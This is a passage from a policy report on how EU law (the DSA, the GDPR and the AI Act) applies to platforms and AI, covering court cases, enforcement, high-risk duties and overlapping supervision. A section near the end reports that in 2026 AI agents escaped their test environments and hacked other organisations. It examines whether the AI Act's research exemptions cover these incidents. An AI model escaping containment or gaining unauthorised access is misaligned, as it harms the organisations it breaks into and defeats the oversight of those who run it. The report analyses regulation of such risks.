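Amazon made a broader challenge, arguing that marketplaces do not create systemic risks and that the strict duties violated its fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. It accepted that the duties were costly, but found that legislators could reasonably expect very large marketplaces to spread illegal products and harm consumers. It also upheld the duties to offer recommendations without profiling and to keep a public advertising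 archive. Amazon said it would appeal.

The Commission charges very large services an annual fee for supervising them. Meta, TikTok and Google had brought five court cases over the fee by March 2025, according to Euronews (2025). In September 2025, the General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court gave the Commission up to 12 months to correct the mistake and kept the fees in place in the meantime.

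No EU court has yet ruled on a DSA fine. X's challenge to its €120 million fine is before the General Court, and on 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes a senior department official who accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach" against American companies. The Commission's spokesman replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens, and that the Commission had plenty of evidence.

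### Why results are slow

Legal caution is one explanation, and the court record supports it. The Italian fine and the supervisory fees both failed in court over questions of legal power and procedure, not over the companies' conduct. The Commission's first decisions will also guide later ones, so a careless decision against X could weaken its cases against other platforms.

More staff at the Commission could also shorten the stage of DSA investigations before preliminary findings, when investigators collect evidence. That stage took between 7 and 15 months in the cases that led to fines, but 24 months in the case on TikTok's addictive design. In 2024, the Commission hired 51 people to work on the DSA, sent about 100 requests for information and opened nine formal proceedings, Euronews reported.

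Litigation by companies explains less of the delay, because most cases begin after a decision and do not normally suspend the company's duties. X had to submit an action plan even while it was challenging its fine. Ireland is an exception, because X has gone to court there during an investigation, and defending such cases takes time the regulator could spend investigating. X asked the High Court to halt Coimisiún na Meán's investigation of its complaints procedures and argued that the regulator had unlawfully passed information to its own supervisory team (The Irish Times' *X accuses Coimisiún na Meán of ‘kicking the can down the road’* (2026)). The Irish Times' *X launches fresh court challenges against Coimisiún na Meán* (2026) reports that X brought more cases in July.

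The effect of American pressure is the hardest to measure. US officials call the DSA censorship, and in December 2025 the State Department barred former commissioner Thierry Breton from entering the United States. The Commission's fines fit the theory that it treats American companies more gently. Chinese-owned marketplaces received €750 million of the €870 million in fines. The Commission also took 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a decision on X, compared with 10 for Temu and 13 for AliExpress. President Trump returned to office during those 17 months.

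These figures have other explanations, though. The decision against X was the first under the DSA, and it is easier to prove that products are unsafe than to prove most of what the Commission suspects American platforms of doing. In 2026, the Commission also opened the Grok case, designated ChatGPT and issued preliminary findings against Meta in April, July and December. Pressure from Washington has not stopped it from starting cases against American companies. It will be easier to judge whether that pressure affects how those cases end once the Commission has decided the Meta and Grok cases.

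## Working alongside the AI Act

The GDPR and the DSA mostly deal with systems that are already in use. The AI Act also requires companies to test and document some systems before selling them, much like the rules for lifts or medical devices. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the Act as a product safety regulation with an added concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR protects a fundamental right directly.

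The Act bans a few practices, sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for some others and leaves the rest largely alone.

### Duties for high-risk systems

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including sorting job applications, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits. Under Annex I, AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

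Suppose a vendor wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. Before the first sale, it must:

- identify and reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
- check its training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination
- write technical documentation, and instructions for the employers who will use the software
- design the software so that it keeps logs and a human can oversee it
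- test its accuracy, robustness and security
- register it in an EU database.

For most Annex III uses, the vendor checks its own compliance, a weakness the Act shares with the DSA's risk assessments. After the sale, the vendor must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The employer must put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it uses the system.

These duties fill two gaps in the older laws. Authorities learn from registration that a system exists, and the vendor has to test for bias, which the GDPR does not require of a vendor that only processes applications on employers' behalf.

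Article 86 adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act does not require a solely automated decision, so a rejected borrower would have it even if a loan officer had studied the file. Under the GDPR, the same borrower would have to show that the software effectively decided the case, which several claimants in Germany failed to do. But Article 86 covers only the uses listed in the Act, which include software that scores prospective tenants' credit but probably not software that ranks them by their hobbies.

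### The dates after the AI omnibus

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and the Council adopted the AI omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up their authorities.

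| Duties | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | 7% of turnover or €35 million |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% or €15 million |
| Disclosure and labelling (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | 3% or €15 million |
| Machine-readable marks from systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 | 3% or €15 million |
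| Ban on "nudification" tools and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | 7% or €35 million |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | 3% or €15 million |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 | 3% or €15 million |

The higher figure is the limit for large companies. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion that neglected its duties for a general-purpose model would face a fine of up to €300 million, half the maximum under the DSA.

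The two later dates do not apply to every system. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council made clear that selling a single unit is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A vendor could therefore sell one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling that version for years without meeting the duties. Vendors who often retrain their models will find it harder to keep the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

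Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But the postponed provisions include Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. A lender can therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that nobody can use Article 86 before then. That argument looks strong, so rejected applicants should continue to rely on the GDPR for now.

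### What the older laws must do in the meantime

Until December 2027, and for longer where a system is exempt, the GDPR remains the main EU-wide check on AI that makes decisions about people. Its closest equivalent to testing before sale is the impact assessment under Article 35, but the organisation that uses the software must carry it out. If 500 employers buy the same hiring tool, the GDPR may require 500 assessments, most of them by people who have never seen how the model works. The AI Act would instead require the vendor to test the tool properly once, before selling it.

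A data protection authority can narrow this gap by collecting and comparing the assessments of a few employers, then using Article 58 to demand information from the vendor, because that power covers processors too. This takes more work than reading a vendor's technical file, and the authority has to know which employers use the tool.

The DSA will remain the main law on recommender systems even after 2027, because the final AI Act does not classify them as high-risk. The European Parliament had wanted in 2023 to include those of very large social networks in that category.

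### Labels and banned images

Article 50 of the AI Act already requires companies to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and organisations that publish deepfakes must label them. More than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on marking and labelling by early August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

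The marks should help networks manage risks under the DSA. A network that can detect a mark automatically is more likely to find AI-generated videos than one that relies on users to declare them. It will still miss videos from tools that leave no mark, and people can remove some kinds of mark.

Labels have a more basic limit, which Soares (2026) discusses with several researchers in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface argues that a chatbot can persuade users even when they know it is a machine, and that a label does not tell them whether its answer is accurate. Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab points out that an image may be obvious satire where it first appears, and so exempt from some of the rules, but misleading once someone reposts it elsewhere. Disclosure under Article 50 therefore does not replace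 the DSA's duty to assess how content affects people.

The ban on nudification tools covers AI systems that produce realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. If a system has a wider purpose, its provider breaks the rules only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. Users break the rules only if they intend to make such images.

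The AI Act's bans on child abuse material and intimate images are simpler to enforce than the older laws because the Commission does not have to show that a company assessed its risks badly. The ban on child abuse material also covers images of children who do not exist, which the GDPR normally does not. However, the ban on intimate images applies only if the image shows intimate parts, so pictures of real women in revealing clothing, which some people made with Grok, can fall outside it. Regulators must still use the GDPR and the DSA for those images.

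### Duties for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The summary may help people use the GDPR, because someone who posted on a large forum could learn that the developer had copied the forum.

Developers of the most capable models have further duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which here include large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control over the model. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

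The GDPR and the DSA contain no such duty. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask whether a model can break into a hospital's network.

Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that most leading Western laboratories signed a voluntary code on how to meet these duties. Meta did not, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign the code still have the legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

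Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate developers and fine them. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory then. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

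According to Soares, the Commission's AI Office, which does this work, had 145 staff in July, including 38 on its safety team and 34 on its regulation and compliance team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right for an office this size, particularly since the AI omnibus has given it much more to supervise.

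### Who supervises AI inside a large platform

Under the new Article 75, only the AI Office can enforce the AI Act against the provider of a system that is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine. The Office also supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, including many chatbots that are not designated under the DSA. Banks' own credit-scoring systems remain mainly under national financial supervisors.

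The AI Office did not take over any work under the GDPR. If a social network adds its own chatbot, several questions go to different authorities:

| Question | Law | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Could the company lawfully train the chatbot on users' posts? | GDPR | Data protection authority, often the Irish one |
| Did it assess the risk to teenagers? | DSA | The Commission's DSA staff |
| Does it stop users from making nudified images of real people? | AI Act | AI Office |
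| Did it test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks? | AI Act, if the model is among the most capable | AI Office |

The second and fourth questions are both about "systemic risk", but in different senses. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplicate work. If a company builds a model into a very large service and manages its risks under the DSA, authorities should presume that the company has met the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

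This works well for election misinformation, which a DSA assessment must cover anyway. It should not help a company that has never tested its model for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, for instance, could not rely on a report about the risks of ChatGPT's search function to show that the model behind it cannot write malicious software.

Recital 32 of the AI omnibus makes the DSA's risk assessments, safeguards and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI inside very large services, while preserving the AI Office's power to investigate. The AI Office will therefore often start from documents that companies wrote for another law. X's early DSA reports had little to do with Grok, so starting from such documents could make the Office slower to notice a problem.

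Under the same recital, authorities may use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees. Suppose DSA inspectors find an internal test in which a chatbot's model wrote working malware. Without the company's consent, they could not pass it on as evidence under the AI Act. The AI Office would have to make its own request and might not know what to ask for. The rule protects companies from open-ended searches, but it seems too strict when both teams work for the Commission and the document concerns a danger to the public.

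As in the bpost case, the authorities must also take each other's fines into account. The AI Office has five years to impose a fine in cases about AI systems. A Commission draft from October would let each of six investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Since the first DSA fines took two years on average, the extension would matter mainly for breaches that are discovered late.

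### Overlapping assessments and joint guidance

A company may have to assess the same system under all three laws. Article 27 of the AI Act will add a fundamental rights impact assessment to the GDPR's impact assessment and the DSA's yearly risk assessment. It will apply to public bodies, some private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

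A company that identifies a systemic risk under the DSA will probably also need an impact assessment under the GDPR, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The guidelines also say that while a user has chosen a feed without profiling, the platform should not keep collecting data to profile them, even in case they switch back.

The AI omnibus lets an organisation reuse or refer to parts of its GDPR assessment in its AI Act assessment. This saves writing, but the two assessments cover different things. A bank might show in its GDPR assessment that it stores applicants' data securely and uses no more than it needs, but for the AI Act it would still have to examine whether its scoring software treats disabled applicants unfairly.

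The omnibus also removes an obstacle to that kind of check. A company may need to know applicants' ethnic origin to find out whether software disadvantages an ethnic group, but the GDPR normally prohibits it from using that information. The new Article 4a allows companies to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, including in systems that are not high-risk. They must first show that other data, such as artificial records, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The article does not require such tests for systems that are not high-risk.

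The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act. In March 2026, the Commission said it would not delay them until the two laws were changed (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). Roccia wrote in June, in *A view from Brussels*, that a draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines might let organisations combine the GDPR and AI Act assessments in one document. No draft appears to have come out by early December, so companies are still working out the overlap for themselves.

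### The agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents.

The GDPR applies only if the agents handled personal data, for example by copying customer records. The hacked organisation would then normally have to report the breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours, even though it was the victim. It is less clear whether the laboratory was a controller, because nobody there decided that the agents should take the records. That argument would be much weaker if its staff found the records in the agents' logs and chose to keep them. If the GDPR applied, the authority could order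 the laboratory to delete the records or improve its security for personal data, but could not set general rules for containing agents.

The DSA offers even less. It does not cover an agent that only a laboratory uses, and any duties it places on Hugging Face do not help against an intruder. If OpenAI later put the same model into ChatGPT, it would have to consider the effects on public security, but the break-in would be long over by then.

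Of the three laws, only the AI Act has duties aimed at what such a model can do. It covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But the same article contains two research exemptions whose scope is disputed.

Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. This exemption is unlikely to cover a model the company intends to sell. Article 2(8), the greater obstacle, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue the Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during testing.

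It stretches the Act's wording to reply that a test becomes a real-world test once the agent is inside another company's network. The Act defines real-world testing as something a company does to gather data about a system's intended purpose, and nobody intended these break-ins. Research on medical AI has also found it hard to distinguish real-world testing from other testing. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* describes possible ways around the rules, such as adding live data to a simulated environment.

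A better reply relies on Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

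The two articles can be reconciled if the duty begins when the model goes on sale but then extends back to its development. On that reading, the Commission could ask a company that now sells the model how it contained the model during testing. If the model was already on sale when the test took place, the exemption for earlier testing would not apply. The outcome may therefore depend on whether each model was on the EU market on the day of the break-in, which is easy to establish.

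A model that the company never sells is the hardest case. Recital 97 of the Act suggests that the duties do not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that writes the code for a commercial chatbot might fail the first condition, and one that hacks a hospital would surely fail the second. But the recital is not binding, and a regulator would prefer to know about an agent capable of hacking before an attack.

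The Commission first asked for information. The AI Office had found the documents that both companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin adds that it also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing at all.

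On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has therefore not accused either company of a breach. It also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. If they had, its case would be stronger, because Article 55 concerns risks "at Union level".

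The rules for AI agents are still developing. In its published answers on the AI Act, the European Commission calls its regulatory thinking about agents "only preliminary".

### Whether a new law was needed

People who favor relying on existing law can point to results. Italy restricted ChatGPT ten days after a data leak, and Ireland took only weeks to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts. The Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, while companies and authorities are still guessing what many of the AI Act's terms mean. The part of the Act that overlaps most with the GDPR, on high-risk systems, does not apply yet. These are good reasons to enforce the GDPR first for decisions about individuals. Enforcing it would not help with the laboratory agents, because the GDPR does not cover a break-in that involves no personal data.

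A second group would repair specific gaps. In 2023, for example, Hacker and colleagues proposed extending parts of the DSA to large generative models. Repairs can take effect faster than a new law. The ban on nudification tools began to apply less than a year after the scandal over Grok's images, whereas more than six and a half years will have passed between the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and the start of its first high-risk duties. But repairs can also weaken a law. In January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported simplifying the AI Act but warned against lowering the protection of fundamental rights (IDPC's *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation* (2026)).

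Legislators usually repair laws after a harm has become visible. Touzet warns in Soares that regulators should not ignore biological risks or loss of control just because no "warning shot" has occurred. This is the main argument for a law aimed at what models can do. Article 55 requires a developer to look for dangerous abilities before anyone has used them, even if the training data contain no names and the model is not part of any platform.

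The laboratory incidents support this position but also show that the present law is incomplete. If the research exemption covers them, the AI Act lets the Commission act on a dangerous model only once the company sells it, although the danger began earlier. Researchers, by contrast, worry that the Act covers too much. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act often fails to account for how AI research works. Legislators could address both concerns by keeping the exemption for ordinary research and adding a narrow duty to contain the most capable models during testing.

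*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, found that each EU digital law is well targeted on its own but that together they create duplicate, inconsistent or unclear duties. Small European firms may suffer more than multinationals, which can better afford lawyers. The study recommends joint guidance and mutual recognition of assessments in the short term, then limited amendments, and eventually a simpler set of laws.

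The complaint is fair for a start-up that sells hiring software, which will have to comply with both the GDPR and the high-risk rules. It is weaker for the DSA's strictest duties and for Article 55, because few small firms have 45 million users or train the most capable models. The study's emphasis on competitiveness also makes it easy to miss that overlap lets regulators act under one law when a case under another fails. After the Rome court annulled Italy's fine on OpenAI, the Commission could still designate ChatGPT under the DSA and question the company under the AI Act. If a single law had covered everything, one mistake about which authority was in charge could have stopped all three actions.
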